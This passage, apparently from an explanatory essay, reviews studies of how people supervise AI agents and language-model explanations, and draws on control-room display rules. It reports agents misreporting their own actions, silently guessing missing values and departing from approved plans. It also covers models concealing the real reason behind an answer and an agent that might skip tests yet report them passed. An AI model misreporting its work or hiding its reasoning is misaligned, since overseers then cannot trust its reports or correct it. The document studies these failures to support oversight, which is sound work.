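In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at the same time, as a busy user might.

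One participant ordered a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. According to the on-screen log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the browser's cart contained two. The log was a running description of the agent's actions, not an independent record of the cart. The live browser view on the same screen came much closer to showing the cart's actual state.

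The cart was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task. On a harder task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the long list of actions repetitive and tiring to read, and many concentrated on the final result.

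The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work, which the researchers made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a process can look reasonable even when the agent has carried out a step incorrectly.

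For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of actions and linked each item to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
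| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

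These effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the increase in confidence starts barely above zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

Still, the checklist's design gives good reason to expect false confidence. A green tick meant that the agent's account described a requirement as met, and the researchers deliberately kept the tick when that account was wrong. The tick helped participants find the relevant text, but it was based on that text, so a tick beside a confident description added no evidence that the description was true.

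### Programmers and the passing check

The Microsoft participants had to decide whether the agent was right, so they knew some answers might be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a situation closer to ordinary work. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent and hand over the code once they were satisfied with it. They required the programmers to run automatic checks first, and explained in the instructions that these covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

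The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that the checks did not catch, and in the remaining two it failed the checks and had a comment identifying the problem. One of the undetected defects was in code for adding up a customer's bill, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example ran correctly, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero.

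The programmers easily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done some extra checking, as the table shows.

| What the programmer did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
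| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed the remaining two defects after more general checks or by reading the code. The most common failure was to check the agent's work without testing anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, the programmer only made checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, which were almost certain to produce another reassuring message. In five tasks, the programmer produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

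The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

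A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect, and that second group had only six people. Over the whole session, programmers were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one, so the effect may not be real.

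The experiment also has no condition without automatic checks, so it can't show how much the passing result reduced the programmers' caution. Programmers resolved between 8 and 75 per cent of the defects depending on the task, so how hard a defect was to find clearly mattered. The failed checks came with an explanation, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning without one.

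### Failures that users describe

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence comes from users' complaints. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. In 10.3 per cent of these, the agent misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In another 11.5 per cent, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. When the agent departed from an approved plan, the plan gave the user a false picture of the work.

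These percentages are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail in these ways. People post about failures that annoy them, and they can't post about a false claim they never discovered. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 regular users which failures they had experienced, the answers did not match the Reddit ranking at all.

The same users generally rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice. They rated misrepresented actions, among others, as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios and don't measure how often people miss failures, but they fit the low detection rates in the experiments.

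Many users whose agent had misrepresented something said they now checked its work themselves. One, whose agent had gone beyond its task, now routinely reviewed the changed lines of code before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary. Software lists those lines by comparing the old and new files, so the list includes changes the agent fails to mention.

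## When the system explains its own reasoning, 2021 to 2026

A list of changed lines shows a programmer what an agent did, but not why. To learn why, the programmer usually has to read text from the agent's own language model, either a reasoning trace that comes before the answer or a justification that comes with it. In a survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they review reasoning traces sometimes or often. The survey recruited people who knew these models well, so other users may read the traces less.

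Unlike the reasons in the convoy task, a language model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. The explanation is fluent whether or not the answer is right, and it may contain the same mistake. For example, a model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty may give that year in both its answer and its explanation.

### One recommendation and its faulty explanations

Suppose the caretaker's building gets an AI system that recommends each evening whether to run the pump overnight. One evening it recommends leaving the pump off and explains, "The tank holds 4,000 litres, and the residents use about 2,500 overnight."

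The system may have based its recommendation on those figures, which would make the explanation faithful. But if the float's transmitter failed yesterday, the 4,000 litres may be yesterday's level, and the tank may now hold only 1,500. The caretaker would find no error in the arithmetic, and could discover the problem only by checking the age of the reading or looking in the tank.

Alternatively, the 4,000 litres may be correct and current, but the system may not use the level in its decision. It may leave the pump off whenever electricity is expensive, and then generate an explanation about the water. This explanation is unfaithful, like the "level low" message on the pump that ran on a timer, but it is harder to expose. The timer's message will eventually appear when the tank is plainly full. A language model can generate a different reason to suit each night, so the caretaker would have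 to compare many nights' recommendations with electricity prices to find the pattern.

The explanation can also be true, current and faithful but irrelevant to the caretaker's decision. Suppose the water company has sent the caretaker a letter saying it will shut off the mains all day tomorrow. The residents will start the day with 1,500 litres and no way to refill the tank. The system has no record of the letter, and its explanation won't remind the caretaker of it.

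More faithful explanations would help only with the electricity prices. The old reading would still be out of date, and the system would still have no information about the letter. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, similarly warns against confusing consistency with correctness.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Early experiments gave little reason to expect explanations to reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which explanations either made no difference or led people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think harder, for example by making them wait before they saw an explanation. People then accepted wrong advice less often, but they also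 accepted correct advice less often.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in these studies took too much work to check. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may need as long to read the AI's explanation as to read the passage, while accepting the AI's answer takes no effort.

They tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one connected to the start, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

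In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. In the small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference, probably because people could solve those mazes without much help. Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave another 170 people the route in words, such as "left, up, right". These people accepted about as many wrong exits as those with no explanation, because they still had to trace the route themselves. In a follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

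Money mattered as well. People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the right exit is worth this much:

0.2 × 50 cents = 10 cents

With the smaller bonus, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent. Someone who skips it may have decided it isn't worth the effort, as the caretaker might decide about an alarm that is nearly always false.

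The maze experiments are good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but they were unusually favourable to explanations. Participants could check the AI's route against the maze walls, which they could see independently of its explanation. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong recommendation came with a visibly impossible route. A language model, however, may give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible fault.

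### Contradictions as a warning

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations written by a language model. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system whose text came mostly from ChatGPT, before giving their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

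| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The links did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

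The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Many participants would have chosen the wrong answer without Theta, so the percentages overstate how many people it misled.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make the share just under half. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83 per cent when it was consistent. A contradiction can thus alert a reader to an error, as disagreement between two gauges can alert an operator to a fault.

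The evidence for this is limited because Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in the explanations for three of the 12 questions rather than planting them, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. About seven in ten participants still accepted the wrong answer when the explanation contained a contradiction.

### Reasoning that crowds out what people know

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a situation like the one with the water company's letter, in which the supervisor knows something the AI doesn't. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired. Participants saw 10 past hiring decisions to help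 them work out what mattered.

In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the experimenters told them that the AI did not have it. In every round, participants first made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final.

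Chen, Gao and Liang randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw only a message that the AI was thinking, one saw a paragraph of its reasoning, and one saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, knowing more than it | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
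| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups did better once they knew the candidates' personality fit, but people who saw the AI's reasoning improved less. They also remained more willing to agree with the AI, even though they knew it lacked the most important rating. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect how often people agreed.

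These effects are statistically reliable but small. When participants knew more than the AI, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 4.4 percentage points, or slightly less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. Accuracy gains differed by 3.2 points between the same two groups, or about two thirds of a decision in 20.

Comparing gains in accuracy also somewhat exaggerates the harm of showing the reasoning, because the groups that saw it started from a higher level. Chen, Gao and Liang report that showing the reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea. For example, if people who see no reasoning improve from 60 to 78 per cent correct and people who see it improve from 62 to 77, the second group gains 3 points less but finishes only 1 point lower.

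Chen, Gao and Liang had a language model rewrite the raw reasoning into short passages before participants saw it, with instructions to give reasons that supported the final decision or to make the decision "clear and unambiguous". These passages resemble the shortened reasoning that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini display, so the experiment is a fair test of what most users see. But the rewriting probably removed most of the doubts and reversals that raw reasoning often contains, and seeing these might have made people more cautious.

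One passage shows how reasoning can be accurate but unhelpful. The AI recommended rejecting a candidate with low education and middling experience, correctly noting that the employer had already rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. However, the same 10 past cases included two candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, only one of whom was hired. Those two ratings alone therefore did not determine who got the job, and the passage gave participants no reason to look at the third rating.

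In the first convoy experiment, the reasons pointed participants to new evidence in the commander's messages, but the hiring AI's reasons referred to ratings people could already see.

### Which errors people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 participants a picture with a short description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict on whether it was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

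| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About one participant in six reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of those who reported one in the faulty reasoning were probably guessing. If 15.5 per cent of people would report an error whatever they read, the share who really noticed the missing step is:

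(39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5) = 0.28

The same calculation gives 63 per cent for contradictions and 60 per cent for invented details. A missing step is harder to notice because it leaves no faulty sentence. Omissions in coding agents' reports on their own work are hard to notice for the same reason.

Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models. Another model, whose judgements largely matched those of two people, flagged a missing step in between 56 and 68 per cent of the samples. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since a writer can reasonably leave out a step that every reader will fill in.

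Park and colleagues also varied the tone, giving some participants cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps" and others confident wording such as "definitely" or "without doubt". For sound and faulty reasoning combined, 50 per cent reported an error when the tone was cautious, 47 per cent when it was neutral and 41 per cent when it was confident. The tone made no significant difference to agreement or trust, so a designer who measured only trust would have missed its effect on error reporting.

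Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 on average, close to the rating when its reasoning was sound, while those who reported an error rated it at 2.0. Noticing an error may have lowered their trust. People who already distrusted the system, or disagreed with its verdict, may also have read more critically.

These detection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Park and colleagues asked every participant directly about errors. But moral judgements are unusually hard to check. Nobody can look up whether a stranger's behaviour is acceptable, whereas people in the maze experiment could see the wall.

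The layout of the reasoning may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning, with 50 people recruited through university classes. Participants looked for planted errors in solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. With a plain series of steps, they found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of sound solutions. When the AI set out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent.

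Participants preferred the version with the plan by only 13 to 11. The accuracy comparison is stronger but still rough, because each layout received about 50 judgements, split between faulty and sound solutions. Each person also saw the same problem in all six layouts, so they had probably worked out the correct steps by the last one. The result still fits the first convoy experiment, where people's ratings were also a poor guide to which display helped them most.

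### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All these experiments tested what people do with an explanation, not whether it described what had produced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier findings that give reason to doubt that explanations do this. In some, an irrelevant cue changed a model's answers but never appeared in its reasoning. In others, a model corrected an error without mentioning it, or gave an answer that ignored the reasoning before it.

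Hao and colleagues instead added a reason to the model's reasoning trace. They gave three openly available models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, in this case Albert Einstein. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted an instruction to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans, or a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

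| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99 per cent of the time, so the text in the trace affected the answer. But the models' later explanations were often unrelated to the inserted reason. A typical explanation was that the list favoured scientists from a variety of fields. That sounds sensible, and somebody who saw only the list and the explanation could not tell that it was false.

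The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list made with an inserted sentence, so they must have asked some models why they had left out an item that was actually there. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 per cent of its lists when the reason was plausible. If none of the disclosures came from those lists, its disclosure rate for the lists that did leave the item out would be:

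35.3 / (100 − 43.6) = 0.63

The same adjustment raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to 7 per cent, so it doesn't change the main result.

Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason about 71 per cent of the time but the extreme one only 18 per cent. A supervisor who tested it with harmless reasons would greatly overestimate how often it discloses disturbing ones. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and found patterns inside the models that they associate with deception. These patterns are suggestive, but the models may also have learned from human writing how people normally answer when asked why they left something out, and people don't normally cite hatred of humans. The explanation misleads the supervisor equally in either case.

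The experiment also used artificial reasons written by someone else. It shows that a trace can influence an answer, but not how often a model's own reasons do.

### What a trace is still good for

These results give a supervisor a reason to read the trace instead of relying on the explanation that follows. Anyone who read the trace in Hao and colleagues' experiment would have seen the sentence about avoiding Einstein. Similarly, if an agent's trace contains a plan to skip the tests and report that they passed, the supervisor has good reason to check the work before accepting it, even if the trace leaves out much else.

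A trace without any sign of trouble is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 jobs, and its trace mentions the shortcut in 60 of them. A supervisor who reads every trace carefully will catch those 60. Of the 940 jobs whose traces mention nothing, 40 still contain a shortcut:

40 / 940 = 0.043

A trace that mentions no shortcut lowers the estimated chance that the system took one from 10 per cent to about 4. That is useful, but the remaining risk is still worrying if a single shortcut could do serious damage. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows how often traces mention the shortcuts a system takes. In practice nobody may know this rate, because investigators can count unmentioned shortcuts only if they find them some other way.

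Errors in a trace are also less informative than they look. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in such traces depend on each other, found that models did not use most of their mistaken steps to reach the final answer. A model may try an approach, get it wrong and abandon it. A supervisor who rejected every answer with a mistake in its trace would therefore discard many correct ones. *ReasoningFlow* warns against predicting whether an answer is right from the validity of the steps alone.

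Long traces take a long time to read, so supervisors may hand the job to another model. Park and colleagues tested this on the same planted errors. With a general instruction, the checking model caught 31 per cent of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound passages. With an instruction that described the kinds of error, it caught 79 per cent with the same rate of false alarms. With an instruction aimed specifically at missing steps, it caught 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound passages. The supervisor therefore still faces the familiar trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

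Many supervisors can't read the full trace. Hao and colleagues tested only openly available models because the companies that run closed models don't publish their traces. A supervisor who sees only a summary can't tell whether it left out an important sentence.

The October 2026 survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* adds that, besides detecting faults, whoever deploys such a system needs a way to check its answers and a rule for when it should answer, revise its answer or decline to give one. A supervisor who finds something odd in a trace but has no other evidence can only guess whether to accept the result.

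### Questioning the explanation

Like the calculated inflow on the caretaker's panel, an explanation may repeat an error from its source. But a language model's explanations seem to have one clear advantage over a gauge, because the caretaker can ask the model questions.

The benefit depends on where the answer comes from. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants first worked however they liked, then tried the same questions again with follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases their answer stayed the same. The other three went from wrong to right, but in two ChatGPT had simply given a correct answer the second time. Participants became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8. With so few people, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from follow-up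 questions, but it shows that people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. Asking it to explain the doubling again would have produced more arithmetic with the same mistake. The participant accepted the answer at first, then looked at the sources and found the error.

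Questions can also reveal an error when the answers contradict each other. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions about individual facts. A frozen gauge would have shown the same number every time. A model that has firmly learned a false date may also repeat it every time, in which case there would be no contradiction to notice.

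People do question these systems in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. When an answer contained something to check and the user stayed on the subject, 29 per cent of users' replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The other replies don't prove that users believed the answer, because the records don't show whether they checked it elsewhere.

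Biswas and Lin point out that a request for confirmation can send the user back to the system that made the claim. The answers often gave users little else to check the claim against. About 32 per cent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent included a web address. A small check suggested that the program used to find these appeals was right about two thirds of the time. After adjusting for this, there were still about 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one with a web address. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved.

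Unlike a gauge, an explanation gives supervisors reasons to accept a reading, and those reasons can hurt them as well as help. Participants in the hiring experiment agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasons, even though they knew what it was missing.

The caretaker could still usefully ask the system, "When did the float take that reading?", provided the caretaker can check the time against the float's own records. Asking "Are you sure?" would be less useful, because it will probably produce another fluent sentence about the 4,000 litres.

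## Marking old, missing and unsupported information, 1981 to 2026

If the panel showed the time of the float's reading beside the number, the caretaker would not have to ask for it. Regulators have advised nuclear plants on marking doubtful data since 1981, and the North American power grid later got its own rules. Much of this advice also suits screens for supervising AI agents, although experiments have tested little of it.

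### What reactor displays should show

The NRC issued the first version of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control rooms, in September 1981. Revision 3, from July 2020, added Section 14, on failing instruments, which applies to every kind of display in the plant. The section has 16 guidelines, each with a code for the documents it came from. The table traces some of the main ones.

| Origin | What the display should do |
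|---|---|
| Control room guidelines, 1981 | Show that the screen is working, for example with a running clock |
| Criteria for safety displays, 1981 | Give each value a status, such as valid, invalid, unvalidated or estimated |
| Research on computer displays, 2000 | Change visibly when a failed instrument makes a value invalid |
| Review of failing instruments, first drafted in 2010 | Distinguish measured values from calculated ones, and alert operators when updates slow down |

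A value is invalid if it has failed a check and unvalidated if the system could not check it, for instance because the second sensor is out of service. The NRC wants unvalidated values to stay on the screen, clearly marked, because a trained operator may still find them useful.

Suppose the caretaker's tank has three level sensors, which read 60, 60 and 0 per cent because one has failed. Their average, 40 per cent, hides the failure because it looks like an ordinary level. A range check that rejects anything below 5 per cent would remove the zero and leave the correct figure. But it would also reject all three readings if the tank ran dry, much as the 60-knot rule rejected angle readings on Air France 447. The guidelines also recommend letting operators call up the individual sensor readings. A caretaker who did this when the tank was dry would see three zeros and have good reason to look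 in the tank.

Software can also compare different kinds of measurement. When a reactor runs steadily, its power depends on how much coolant flows through the core and how much the coolant warms up on the way:

power = coolant flow × temperature rise × a constant

If the flow reading falls by a fifth while the power and the rise in temperature stay the same, at least one of the three readings must be wrong.

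Frozen values are harder to detect. A level reading stuck at 60 per cent passes any range check, and it agrees with the other instruments until the real level changes. The running clock recommended in 1981 shows only that the computer is still drawing the screen. A clock on the caretaker's tablet would keep running while the tablet showed a water level two hours old. An alert about slow updates comes closer to revealing the problem, but none of the 16 guidelines requires a display to show when the sensor took each reading.

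### The basis for the guidelines

The NRC published the research behind Section 14 in December 2025, more than five years after the guidelines. The researchers reviewed earlier standards, experiments and plant failures, and other specialists then commented on a draft. Neither step involved comparing crews who had the recommended marks with crews who did not.

The researchers also examined 22 ways one controller could fail at an existing plant. The controller operates a valve that supplies water to a steam generator. Five failures would leave the operators to control the valve by hand, with a message on a screen but no audible alarm. The other 17 would not disturb the plant at once, and nothing in the control room would reveal 8 of them. For example, the controller could no longer detect whether its backup computer was working, and the crew might find out only when they needed the backup.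 This analysis shows what information operators would lack, but not how they would respond.

The NRC lists six subjects that need more research. It calls for tests of faulty sensors that use professional operators and realistic faults. It found little published experience of computer displays failing in working plants, and little research on faults outside sensors and automation. It also wants researchers to compare methods for predicting which faults will mislead operators, plan backups more systematically and study the effects on maintenance staff.

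NUREG-0700 is guidance for the agency's reviewers and is not legally binding, so a plant's designers can propose another way to handle a failed reading.

### Rules for the power grid

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarm software had stopped. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, later wrote standards that cover this kind of failure. A 2015 draft of *TOP-010-1* required companies that operate transmission lines to have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data and to resolve problems that affected their assessments of the grid. A companion standard, *IRO-018-1*, applies to the coordinators who oversee larger regions.

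According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, the two standards require companies to tell operators when real-time alarms fail, show them the quality of the information from their monitoring and analysis tools, and correct deficiencies in that quality.

NERC's rules are binding on companies, unlike the NRC's guidelines. A later version, *TOP-010-1(i)*, sets severity levels for violations. NERC also rates the risk that each violation poses, and it proposed changes to those ratings in a November 2016 filing, after FERC issued an order that September.

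NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors to check that alarms still work. A heartbeat is a signal a program sends at regular intervals, and a watchdog raises an alert when the signal stops. If the alarm program sent a signal every minute and the watchdog waited for three missing signals, operators would learn of a failure within about four minutes. FirstEnergy's operators took about an hour and a half to suspect that their alarm program had failed.

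A heartbeat can give false reassurance if it comes from the wrong part of the program. After FirstEnergy's staff restarted the server, the alarm program was running but still frozen. A heartbeat that showed only that the program was running would probably have continued, but a test alarm that had to pass through the whole system would not have appeared. NERC allows the monitor to be part of the main system or separate from it. A separate monitor is safer because a failure of the main computer is less likely to stop it too.

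Companies must also describe how they will show operators the quality of their analysis results. NERC's example criteria include whether a calculation reached a solution and how well the solution matches the measured data. Such a mark would have been appropriate for the regional operator's state estimator in 2003, which inaccurate data had made ineffective hours before the blackout. But the rule lets each company choose how to show the quality and does not establish which marks operators will notice.

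### Show how old the data are

An old reading usually looks the same as a new one, so the supervisor needs to know when the sensor took it. The accidents involving ships, planes and power grids support this rule. Experiments also show that old data can cause mistakes. For example, Bryant and Smith's volunteers shot more friendly targets when their map was 10 seconds out of date.

The evidence that showing the age of data would help is much weaker. A warning about the delay made no detectable difference to those volunteers. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw the age of a report in hours accepted more wrong advice than those who saw only the reasons. The case for displaying data age therefore depends mostly on accidents and expert judgement. A number alone may also be the wrong way to show age, because the supervisor still has to work out what has changed since the data was recorded.

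Software can detect when some of the information on an agent's screen is out of date. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests at 10:05 and they pass, then edits the code at 10:20. The screen could show both times and leave the user to compare them, but marking the test result as out of date as soon as the agent saves the edit would be more useful. The software could do the same for a price the agent copied from a website if it can detect that the website has changed. Otherwise, it can show only when the agent read the page.

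### Show measured state apart from commands

Equipment does not always respond to a command, so a light that shows the command can be wrong when the supervisor most needs it. Three Mile Island is the best-known example. The Halden experiment with the leaking relief valve indirectly supports this, because crews with an accurate indication did far better than crews with a false one. However, both groups' panels were supposed to show the valve's measured position. The experiment did not compare a command light with a position light, so it shows how much an accurate indication matters, but not how often a plainly labelled command light would mislead a crew.

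On an agent's screen, this rule means showing separately what the agent intends to do, the commands it has issued and the results. "Run the tests" should stay in the list of intentions until the log contains a command that runs them. The word "passed" should appear only after the test program returns that result.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing an agent's plan, execution log and self-report together. Their display would match planned steps with logged actions so the user could see which steps the agent had skipped. They have not tested it with users.

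### Make a failed value look failed

A failed instrument should not keep showing a normal-looking reading. The NRC suggests, for example, that a failed meter's needle should move off the scale. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty, by contrast, kept sending believable positions after it had lost the satellite signal.

This rule also depends mainly on accidents and expert judgement, because there is little experimental evidence for it. Two crews at Halden reported less trust in displays that gave wrong information than in displays where information was missing, but two crews are too few to show a general effect. The other Halden crews, whose water levels stuck just above 12 per cent, show that an unmarked failure can delay people, but no group saw the same failure with a mark.

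Even a clear mark may not be enough. Citing a study of pilots by Brou and colleagues, the NRC warns that people who detect a fault can't always manage it. Its guidelines therefore also call for displays that help operators find the cause and switch to a backup.

For an agent, the equivalent of a failed sensor is a page that does not load, a command that returns an error or a fact that the agent cannot find. The screen should then show that the information is missing. When Microsoft's browsing agent could not find the youth price for an aquarium pass, it often estimated one. An empty box marked "youth price not found" would have shown the user what to look up. The software can reliably mark missing information when a page or command returns an error, but it may not detect that an agent has guessed a number.

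### Keep an independent source

A second reading helps a supervisor find a fault only if it can conflict with the first. This rule has the best experimental support of the four. In Reising and Sanderson's experiment, the students who had both a graphic and a full set of sensors were the only group to diagnose more than half the faults correctly. The American crews who doubted a false flow reading had also seen a water level that was inconsistent with it.

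The two Halden crews who compared wrong and missing readings detected most of the faults, usually after someone drew the whole crew's attention to a strange reading. The crew then checked other indicators. Sometimes they opened a valve or took another action that should have changed the reading in a known way, and saw that it did not change. The extra instruments were useful only once somebody had become suspicious. When the crews missed a fault, they had been concentrating on the procedure or on another part of the accident.

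An agent's execution log can provide the second reading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted more than 20,000 claims from agents' self-reports by type. About 63 per cent were about something the agent had done, 32 per cent described an outcome and 5 per cent were about something the agent had not done. These types need different evidence. A claim that the agent edited a file can link to the edit, but a claim that a bug is gone needs a link to a test that would fail if the bug were still there.

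The table shows how a screen might mark four claims by the agent that was correcting a shop's invoices.

| Claim | What the records show | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I corrected the date code" | The agent changed the file at 10:20 | Link to the change |
| "All tests pass" | The tests passed at 10:05, before the change | Out of date |
| "I sent the fix to the server" | No command sends anything to the server | No supporting record |
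| "I did not touch the payment code" | No logged command changes a payment file | Link to the full list of changed files |

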